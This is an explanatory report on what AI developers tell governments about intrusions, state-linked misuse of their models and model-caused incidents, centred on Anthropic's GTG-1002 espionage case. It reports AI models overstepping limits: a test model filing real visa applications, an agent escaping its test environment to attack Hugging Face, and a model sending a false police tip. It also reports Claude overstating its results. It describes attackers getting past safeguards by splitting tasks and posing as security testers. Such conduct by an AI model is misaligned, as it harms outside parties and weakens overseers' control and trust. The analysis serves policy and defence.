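# What AI developers tell governments about intrusions and state-linked activity

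## What can be reported, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI systems learn of attempts to break into the companies themselves and of use of their products by people working for foreign states. Governments want to know about both, but often hear of them only if the company reports them. In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company told its staff that April but did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement, according to Fortune (2024). By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

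The contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI, which would have had to report a breach of its own defences to the FBI, while Anthropic was describing customers it had caught attacking other people.

### Four kinds of event

An intrusion is unauthorised access, or attempted access, to an AI company's own systems, staff accounts, code or model weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer is the victim and holds most of the evidence, in its access logs and in the memory of staff who noticed something odd. A government has reason to want that evidence because nobody can take back stolen weights and the same attacker may be inside other companies that have not noticed yet. An intelligence agency may also recognise methods that a company's security team has never seen.

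State-linked account abuse is the use of a developer's product for hacking, espionage or influence operations by people assessed to be working for a government. That assessment is called an attribution, a judgement of who is behind an activity, stated with a level of confidence. The main victims are organisations other than the developer. The group in the 2025 campaign targeted roughly thirty, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. The developer has the account records and the operators' requests to the model, while the targets have any traces the attack left in their networks. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so it could not see anything the group did with another company's model. A government can try to combine the evidence from these sources, and it can warn targets that the developer cannot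 reach.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it is disputed when done at scale and against the provider's terms. A customer, perhaps using many accounts, can do it without breaking in, by sending questions and keeping the answers. The developer is again the victim, though its loss is at first commercial. Its evidence is incomplete, because it can see a pattern of queries but only whoever trained on the answers has proof of how they were used. Governments take an interest when the suspected copier is foreign. In a memorandum of October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department set up an AI task force so that American leadership in the field would "be safeguarded against compromise" (quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). That phrase is broad enough to cover distillation.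 Of the four kinds of event, distillation has the weakest claim to be a security incident, and a company that reports it is also complaining about a competitor.

In a model-caused incident, a developer's own model acts on outside systems without authorisation. No hacker or foreign state need be involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. The victim in such a case is whoever runs the outside system. The developer has the record of what the model did, while the victim may see only some odd form submissions. Governments want to hear about these incidents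 because they run some of the affected systems, and because the incidents give them a rough idea of how well developers control their models.

Incidents caused by AI models don't involve espionage, but they have shaped the channels for reporting other incidents. Much of what the US government set up in the autumn of 2026 was a response to them. On October 16 three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agencies use the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and undermines its operator's controls. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. President Trump had told the federal government to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence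 Force"* (2026). National Law Review (2026) explains that a control incident originates with an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information.

The federal term "control incident" does not quite match "model-caused incident". It includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, but the agencies exclude actions that an adversary directed, for example by prompt injection (planting text that a model follows as an instruction). The 2025 campaign therefore remains a case of misuse. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the operators had tricked it into doing so, partly by breaking the attack into small tasks that looked innocent.

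Some events fit two reporting categories. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had a model-caused incident to report, and Hugging Face had an intrusion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, has been considering a simpler division for its main incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would therefore include both a foreign hacking team's use of Claude, which calls for a counter-intelligence officer, and a test model's visa applications, which call for an engineer.

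### The recipients in Washington

No one office takes all of this. The main ones are:

- The FBI investigates computer crime and foreign espionage inside the United States, and has a seat on the Justice Department's AI task force.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public bodies to defend their networks, and receives reports of cyber incidents.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and advises on defence against foreign hackers; its Super Intelligence Security Center accepts voluntary reports from AI developers.
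- CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, is part of NIST and went by the name CAISI until the autumn of 2026.
- Congress writes the law and questions companies through letters and hearings, but it does not pursue attackers.
- The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, has the job of building a reporting system for developers, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

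The October practices set out a sequence for reporting control incidents. The developer first tells the parties whose systems its agent compromised, including any the agent only passed through on the way to its target. It then makes any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement. After that, it may volunteer an account to CAISSI and the NSA's centre, and it publishes where required. According to National Law Review's summary, the voluntary accounts should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. The document is less useful to a company that discovers a foreign intelligence service among its customers, because the agencies wrote it for a different problem.

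A government office can also be the injured party, and then it hears from the developer on that footing. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications directly. Nor are the recipients all American: OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

### Government reports and public disclosure

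A government report is information that a company gives to an authority, confidentially or not. A public disclosure is an account of an incident that the company publishes, whether or not an authority heard about it first. A company can make both, as Anthropic did in 2025, or neither.

A company can include details in a confidential report that it might leave out of a published account. It can name the suspect accounts and the victims, some of whom would not want their names in the press. It can also attach indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file hashes, that let others look for the same attacker. The attacker can read a published account too, so there are honest reasons to leave details out of it, as well as less honest ones.

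The visa episode shows how large the gap can be. Anthropic informed the State Department on Thursday, October 8, 2026. The next day it published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems, according to Axios coverage cited in Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The details of the applications (19 in August, one in May) came from a State Department official rather than from Anthropic's report.

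Reports to government vary in formality. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Under these definitions, a developer's analyst who calls an FBI contact about a strange cluster of accounts is sharing information, while a company that files a notice because an event has crossed a threshold is reporting an incident. The analyst can reasonably hope to get some information in return, but the company may receive only an acknowledgement.

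A report is required when a law, regulation or contract obliges the company to make it, and voluntary otherwise. Official language can blur this distinction. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force called notification an obligation, but according to Aydogan it specified no penalty for a company that did not report. Under its charter, the force has still to examine whether to recommend a legal duty to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The announced obligation is therefore closer to strong pressure than to a rule.

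National Law Review expects the voluntary October practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, even though the agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. If they do, a company would not break the law by ignoring them but might have to justify that decision in a lawsuit.

### What the public record leaves out

A developer that has never published anything about an intrusion may not have had one. It may also have had one and failed to notice, noticed and told nobody, or told the FBI in confidence. Outsiders cannot tell which of these four happened, and there are cases close enough to the last three that silence cannot be taken to mean there was no intrusion.

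Developers sometimes fail to notice even what their own models do. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company took 72 days to detect it. A careful foreign operator could presumably go unnoticed for longer. A developer may also notice an intrusion and tell no outsider. OpenAI did this after a breach in 2023, which became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024, as SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) recounts.

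Confidential reports are the hardest to find, but officials occasionally mention one. On December 2, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies did not name the cryptography and said only that they had assessed the matter with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The companies reported research findings rather than intrusions, but the case shows that when a confidential channel is working, the public learns little more than that a report was made.

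Outsiders now mostly see the cases that companies chose to publish. Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign, for example, covers accounts that it found and banned. No company can report a campaign that it never detected, and few will volunteer one that they detected late and handled badly. The published cases therefore probably make developers look better at catching state-linked users than they are, although outsiders cannot tell by how much. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies, since a company with many published cases may just search harder, or publish more readily, than its rivals.

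There is at least an estimate of how many model-caused incidents go undisclosed. Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 between July and October 2026, according to the TechRadar column, whose author puts the true number at more than 80 by his own tally. He co-founded Mitiga, a security company, and has a commercial interest in alarm, so I would treat the higher figure as a guess. Some underreporting is plausible, though. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI firms often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Independent researchers are much less likely to find an intrusion into a developer's internal network, or a hostile account on its service, because the developer controls the logs they would need.

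Lawmakers may not see much more than the public does. In a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models can do or whether the companies keep their own security commitments. The signatories want binding rules, which gives them a reason to emphasize the problem. Yet an official who opposes slowing AI development has voiced a similar worry about relying on the companies' word. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in an October interview that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while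 officials kept the power to check. Such an audit could test whether a developer's safeguards work as claimed, but it would be less likely to find a break-in that the developer had missed unless the auditors also examined the logs.

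## From a suspicious account to a report

A developer's logs hold far more than its staff could read, so the search for state-linked accounts begins with software that flags odd behaviour. People then investigate the flagged account, look for related accounts, judge who is behind them, ban them, warn the victims and tell the authorities. Some companies also publish their findings. These steps overlap, and a company may ban accounts while still working out who runs them.

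The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 went through all of these steps. Anthropic calls the operators GTG-1002, from "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it catches abusing AI. Most public information about the case comes from Anthropic's own 13-page report, press interviews and testimony to Congress.

### Flags and false alarms

Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for misuse. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, described two kinds at a December 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Classifiers are models trained to sort requests, in this case by whether they look like part of a hacking operation. YARA rules are patterns that security staff write, and were originally used to recognise malware. In mid-September 2025 one of these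 automated systems raised an alarm, and Anthropic's investigators took over.

The attackers had already begun by then, though Graham said Anthropic caught them within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity. They had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity persisted. Representative Seth Magaziner told Graham that a request for help in finding weaknesses should be flagged immediately. But security testers routinely make such requests, and many of them are Anthropic's customers. A developer that flags every such request will have its investigators chasing legitimate users, but one that waits for sustained activity might never detect a group that works slowly.

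At the campaign's peak, the attackers' system made thousands of requests, often several a second, and Anthropic's staff used Claude to help analyze the data during their ten-day investigation. Claude often overstated its results during the attacks, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. This hindered the attackers, as Anthropic notes, but it also hinders investigators, because a log in which Claude reports a successful break-in does not prove that one happened. The best way to check is to look at the target's own logs.

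Anthropic wrote that it had validated a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, but did not explain how it validated them. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, put the number at "as many as four" in a press interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces. An agency receiving this report would want to know which intrusions the victims had confirmed.

### Which accounts belong together

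The attackers spread the work over many accounts and hid their connections behind a relay network they controlled. An investigator who looked at one account would have seen only part of the campaign, and that part would probably have looked innocent. Investigators generally link accounts through payment details, network addresses, hours of use and repeated wording. Anthropic did not explain in its report which links it relied on.

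A developer that links accounts too cautiously leaves part of the operation running, but one that links them too freely bans people who merely share a commercial privacy service with a spy, and may pass their names to the police. Stolen credentials can also mislead investigators. One criminal group in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) ran attacks for about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one of its victims. An investigator who relied only on the name on that account would have reported the victim as the culprit.

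### How sure is "high confidence"?

Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. In US intelligence reporting, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Anthropic did not define the phrase, and its report gave no evidence for the attribution.

Klein later described some of the evidence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not share. A month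 later Graham gave Congress much the same evidence, adding that the operators took lunch breaks and that the relay network had provided technical evidence.

Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Office hours point to a time zone, but China shares its zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. Observing a Chinese holiday is more specific, though an outsider could do that to pass for Chinese. Neither clue shows whether the operators worked for the government or a private company. The case for state sponsorship therefore rests mainly on the choice of targets and the overlap with known groups, and outsiders cannot examine the overlap because Anthropic has kept the details private.

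Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models would have little reason to use Claude, where an American company could watch it. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that they chose Claude because it was good at coding and at carrying out long tasks. His explanation seems more likely, since the attackers went to some trouble to hide, but outsiders can't test either one.

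The wording of the attribution has also changed from one account to the next. In his testimony, Graham attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. At the same hearing, Magaziner said that the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country", although Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". That may only be house style, but a reader cannot tell whether the company has become less sure. An agency that receives only the conclusion, without the evidence or the confidence level, has the same difficulty.

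### Bans and warnings

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. Each ban stops one account from doing further harm, but it also alerts the operators before the investigation is finished, and they may abandon their other accounts or move to another company's model. A developer that waits until it has mapped the whole operation gets better evidence, but the attackers can harm more victims in the meantime. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to go from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems. At that speed, early bans look like the better choice.

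Banning attackers' Claude accounts doesn't remove them from networks they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer-term operations, and in at least one intrusion the attackers created a new user account that would let them back in. Those intrusions could have continued without Claude, and only victims who knew about them could end them.

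Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It did not say how many it notified, when, or whether they included organisations that had kept the attackers out. A warning can fail to get through for ordinary reasons. A developer may have only a network address and have to guess whose it is. Its email may reach a company that has never dealt with the developer, where a sensible employee takes an urgent message about hacking for a scam. A national cyber agency can help, because its call is harder to ignore and it can ask its counterparts abroad to pass on a warning.

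### The handover

Anthropic wrote that it "coordinated with authorities" during the investigation and notified "relevant authorities and industry partners". It did not name the authorities. At the December hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company. Graham replied that he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Representative Dale Strong asked how much the department and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. He runs a testing team and may never have had to call the FBI, so his answers are not evidence that nobody did. But Congress did not learn in public at the hearing who had received the report.

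Graham was asked whether he was comfortable with how quickly industry and government were sharing threat intelligence. He said that it should "always happen faster and more". In his written testimony, he asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the government, like those in critical infrastructure sectors.

Even if everything before this stage went well, a report can still fail because it reaches an office with no power to act, arrives after the attackers have moved on, or contains too little detail. An agency cannot do much with the news that a group linked to China has been active. It needs network addresses and times to search for the group elsewhere, and it would like to read the requests themselves to understand what the group was after. Whether a developer may hand those over depends on the law.

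### What a company may volunteer

The main limit in US law is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and data that people entrust to computer companies. It applies to companies that offer the public an electronic communication service, such as email, or a remote computing service, which stores or processes customers' data. Unless an exception applies, these companies may not knowingly disclose the contents of users' communications to anyone, or customer records to a US government body.

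The Act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. For an AI developer, that would cover a user's requests, uploaded files and the model's answers. It would probably also cover a summary of them, since a note that a user asked for help breaking into a bank conveys the substance of the request. Account data are the records kept alongside the conversation, such as the customer's name, payment details, network addresses and login times. In the GTG-1002 case, the logs showing that the operators kept office hours and took lunch breaks were account data, and the evidence that they posed as security testers came from content.

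Account data are easier to share, because a company may give them to anyone except a governmental entity, which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A developer can therefore send a suspect's network addresses to a rival AI company or a foreign government more freely than to the FBI. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI developers under agreements it already had with them.

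The exception people usually have in mind lets a company give a governmental entity both content and account data if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company does not have to disclose anything, and it needs no court order to do so. An attack that was about to shut down a hospital's systems could qualify, but the theft of a chemical manufacturer's trade secrets would not, however serious for national security, unless someone's safety depended on it. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as an espionage campaign, which would be hard to fit into this exception.

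Other exceptions might fit better, though none fits neatly:

- A company may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. That suits a developer dealing with fraudulent accounts or distillation, but it is less clear that it covers information meant to protect the attackers' other victims.
- A company may give law enforcement content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. A developer that runs classifiers to find such content will struggle to call the discovery inadvertent.
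- A company may disclose with the user's consent. Developers can write permission into their terms of service, and then have to hope that a court accepts a click on the terms as consent to being reported.

It is also debatable whether the Act covers chatbots at all. Anthropic could argue that it is the intended recipient of what people write to Claude, since they are not obviously using it to send a message to somebody else, and the Act lets a recipient disclose what it receives. It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as a remote computing service. The Act bans such a service from disclosing content only where the provider may not access the data for purposes beyond storage and processing. Some developers use conversations to train models, so the ban may not apply to them. The 1986 text is unclear on this, so a cautious lawyer will assume that the Act applies, even to the messages of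 foreign spies. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the related protections extend to foreigners whose messages are stored in the United States.

The 2015 sharing act, while in force, offers a separate route for technical threat data. Otherwise, a developer that cannot find an exception can wait for an agency to seek the data. The agency can ask the developer to preserve records for 90 days while it seeks legal authority, and can renew the request for another 90. It can then use a subpoena to get basic account details, a court order for fuller records and, in practice, a warrant for content. This procedure protects users who turn out to be innocent, but it is slow compared with a campaign that could break into a target in an afternoon. After the GTG-1002 disclosure, the US law firm Paul, Weiss advised AI developers to expect interest from national-security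 and law-enforcement officials and to learn the laws those officials would invoke.

Anthropic did not say in its report which legal basis it used or whether it gave the authorities any content. Publishing what users asked a model to do arguably also discloses content, even with the names removed. Developers regularly publish such descriptions, so their lawyers presumably think consent or some other exception allows this.

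### Publication and the critics

Anthropic published its account on November 13, 2025, about two months after the alarm, and had to correct a figure the next day. Its blog post had originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says that Claude made thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The mistake greatly exaggerated the speed of the attack, which the post had presented as alarming. Journalists also made mistakes. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, which was roughly the number they had tried to breach.

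Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) discussed the claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic based the estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. In its report, Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical" work and says people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of total effort, while Graham described it to Congress as a share of tasks. In the report's two worked examples, a person spends 2 to 20 minutes reviewing for every one to six hours of work by Claude. The human share of the time in these examples is about 14 per cent at most.

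None of these measures seems to include building the software that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this and that it was the hardest part. People also chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, so "90 per cent autonomous" is a poor description of the whole operation. Claude could still plausibly have done 80 to 90 per cent of the work once the system was running, and Klein's estimate that the same work would otherwise have needed about ten people suggests that the automation mattered.

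The report contained no indicators of compromise, and security researchers complained that this left other defenders with nothing to look for. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, called the techniques "off-the-shelf" and said that existing tools could already detect them. The offensive-security specialist djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, listed what such a report normally includes: domain names, file hashes, the tools used and advice on protecting a network. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also put indicators first among the missing details. Some researchers called the story "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models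 out of existence. Meta had released such models, so he was not a neutral observer.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks but agreed that defenders needed more information. She wanted to know how often people had stepped in, where the model had failed and which tasks AI had actually sped up.

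Klein's answer addresses part of the complaint. Private sharing warns the companies most likely to see the attackers next without alerting the attackers. But it doesn't help a small manufacturer that has no agreement with Anthropic. Still, published indicators might have helped less than the critics implied. The attackers relied on common open-source tools, so file hashes would have matched legitimate testers as well as spies. Addresses from the relay network would have been more useful, at least until the attackers replaced them.

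Still, other companies had shown that a fuller account was possible. Volexity, a security firm, had included indicators in its report that October on another group with suspected links to China, which it believed was using AI. In a report the same month, OpenAI matched the behaviour it saw to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

Anthropic has less of an excuse on attribution. Within weeks Klein and Graham were talking openly about working hours, holidays and targets, so secrecy cannot have been the reason for leaving those out of the report. Anthropic could have included a short paragraph on them and said that it was withholding other evidence, which would have let readers judge how much they were taking on trust. Its September 2026 report does some of this. For a Russian espionage group, it includes a section for indicators of compromise, names the malware and says that its attribution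 is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that others already track, so outsiders can compare those details with what they know.

### Confirmation from outside

Congressional attention to the GTG-1002 case does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, its chairmen described the campaign as an established event and called it "consequential for U.S. homeland security". Their footnotes cite Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article. Graham then repeated the company's findings under oath at the hearing. The oath gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate, but the testimony is not a second source.

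MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to classify attacks, also lists the campaign, as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry closely follows Anthropic's description of the techniques. It attributes the campaign to "a likely China nexus espionage actor", which is weaker than Anthropic's own wording and does not mention state sponsorship. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as lacking evidence and said that the government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The ministry would be expected to deny the accusation whether or not it was true.

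Better confirmation would have to come from others with their own evidence. A victim could compare its logs with the times and addresses in Anthropic's warning, and an intelligence agency could compare the relay network with what it knows about groups it already tracks. The companies that received indicators could look for the same operators among their customers. Any of them may prefer to keep the results private, and an agency that confirms an attribution risks revealing how it knows.

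## State-linked misuse: the published record

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI published the first joint account of state hackers using a commercial chatbot. OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used its models for modest work, such as translating technical papers, fixing scripts, drafting phishing emails and reading up on satellite communications. Microsoft already tracked all five and supplied the names. OpenAI believed at the time that its models gave hackers little they could not get elsewhere.

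The latest reports describe more serious activity. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrite the malware until the products could not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now publish regularly about abuse of their models, but each tends to cover different things, so their reports are hard to combine.

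### What each company publishes

OpenAI writes mostly about influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. It has studied 30 since early 2024, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) still combined state-linked cases with ordinary crime. It covered accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian-origin network, and a fake dating agency that preyed on young men in Indonesia. Later reports each had a single theme. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts from China. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described users in Russia who promoted a supposed institute in Israel. An October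 report covered one campaign from Russia and another from Iran.

Google can see more of an attack than the other two because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, covers the last quarter of 2025 and includes hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, UNC2970, a group linked to North Korea, used Google's Gemini model to research its targets. An earlier edition described hackers who got past Gemini's safeguards by posing as students in hacking contests, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers.

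Microsoft's threat reports draw on what the company sees across Windows, email and its cloud services, so AI misuse is only one part of them. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of infecting devices through hotel wifi. Anthropic's September report links that method to the Russian hackers with the self-repairing malware, who had used Claude. Microsoft had seen how the malware reached its victims, and Anthropic had seen the hackers building and running the operation.

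Anthropic published its report on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It uses 39 group labels and adds five unlabelled cases on biology. About a dozen of the labelled cases involve hacking, surveillance or influence work that Anthropic ties to a government, and the number rises if one includes weapons research or looser links to a state. They include:

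- a Chinese municipal police unit that monitored a prominent dissident account overseas;
- two Iranian security units, one of which built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities;
- a consultant who built a phone-interception system for Mali's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards;
- an operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, who ghost-wrote testimony intended for the UN Human Rights Council.

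North Korea is missing from that list, but Anthropic had reported a North Korean employment scheme in August 2025. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described similar schemes in which people used ChatGPT to apply for remote technology jobs under false pretences. OpenAI could not determine their nationality and said only that their behaviour matched schemes others had connected to North Korea.

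| Report | States named | State-linked cases | Activity | Technical detail | Claim about telling authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | 5 groups | Research, scripting, phishing drafts | Group names and techniques | Names no agency |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Several hacking groups | Target research, phishing, coding | Names of groups and malware | Google's summary mentions disabled accounts and stronger safeguards |
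| OpenAI, June 2026 | China | 2 clusters | Influence | Screenshots and hashtags; no list of indicators | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Russia | 1 campaign | Influence | Names a website and some Telegram channels | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia, China, Iran, UAE, Mali | About a dozen | Hacking, surveillance, influence | Indicators for many cases, some malware names | "Authorities", where appropriate; one Iranian case says "government authorities" |
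| OpenAI, October 2026 | Russia, Iran | 2 campaigns | Influence | Names the front organisation and its invented head | Told "relevant authorities" about both |

### Who was told

Anthropic begins its September report by saying that it shared intelligence "with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate", but its descriptions of individual cases are often narrower. It reports going to "government authorities" in only one of the cases labelled state-linked, which involved an Iranian user who gathered information on US warships. It uses the same phrase in a case about the criminal extortion group ShinyHunters and in a biology case involving a state-sponsored grant for research on a virus.

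The account of a missile-building cell in northern Yemen describes the recipients of shared information as "public- and private-sector partners", which could mean the FBI or a national laboratory. For Russian state media and three Iranian propaganda bodies, the recipients were "industry and research partners". The accounts of four Chinese surveillance operations mention bans and better detection but no sharing. There is also no mention of sharing in the account of a Chinese researcher who built software for choosing air-defence targets and, partway through, switched its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

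Anthropic may have told authorities about these cases even where the report doesn't mention it. In the introduction to its surveillance cases, the company says it shared intelligence with authorities "as appropriate" when an operation had effects beyond its own service, and it makes a similar general claim in the weapons section. A company might also leave out a recipient's name at the recipient's request. The report doesn't show whether anyone in Washington or Taipei heard about the Taiwan software before September 10.

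The order of events is also hard to establish. Anthropic never names an agency, and the virus case is the only one for which it gives even the month it shared its findings. It says it banned the accounts and shared the findings at the end of its investigation in May 2026. In the warship case, it lists the ban before the sharing, but the order of a list in a press document is weak evidence of which happened first.

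OpenAI's wording has changed too. In October 2025 it said that it would "where appropriate, share insights with partners", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. In its reports of June and August 2026, it did not say that it had told any authority. In October 2026 it said that it had shared information on both campaigns with "relevant authorities", according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The October 2026 campaigns had reached far more people, which may explain the difference. OpenAI may also see publication as a way of telling governments, since it gave helping them as one reason for releasing the June report. A published report is enough for an agency that wants to understand a trend, but an agency that wants the account names still has to ask for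 them.

Sometimes the obvious recipient of a report is responsible for the misuse, as in Mali, where the intelligence service was the customer. The UAE case presents a different problem, because the Emirates are a security partner of the United States and an American official might not welcome the report. Anthropic says it shared indicators from that case with other companies.

### Three cases from an agency's side

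Anthropic found that GTG-20006, the Russian group, had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. They used a platform that relied partly on device-code phishing to take mail from at least eight organisations. In device-code phishing, a victim enters a code on a genuine sign-in page, which lets the attacker into the account. The hackers also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, redirected guests' traffic to their own servers and tried to infect the guests' devices. They were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine.

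An agency could call the hotel suppliers, tell the drone makers what they had lost and advise ministries to switch off device-code sign-in where nobody needs it. File hashes would be less useful, because the group's agents kept rebuilding any malware that security products recognised. Arrests would be even harder. Anthropic published one operator's online handle, JackPoterz, which might help an intelligence service but is far from enough for an indictment. Anthropic does not say in its account of the case whether it warned the hotels or the drone makers.

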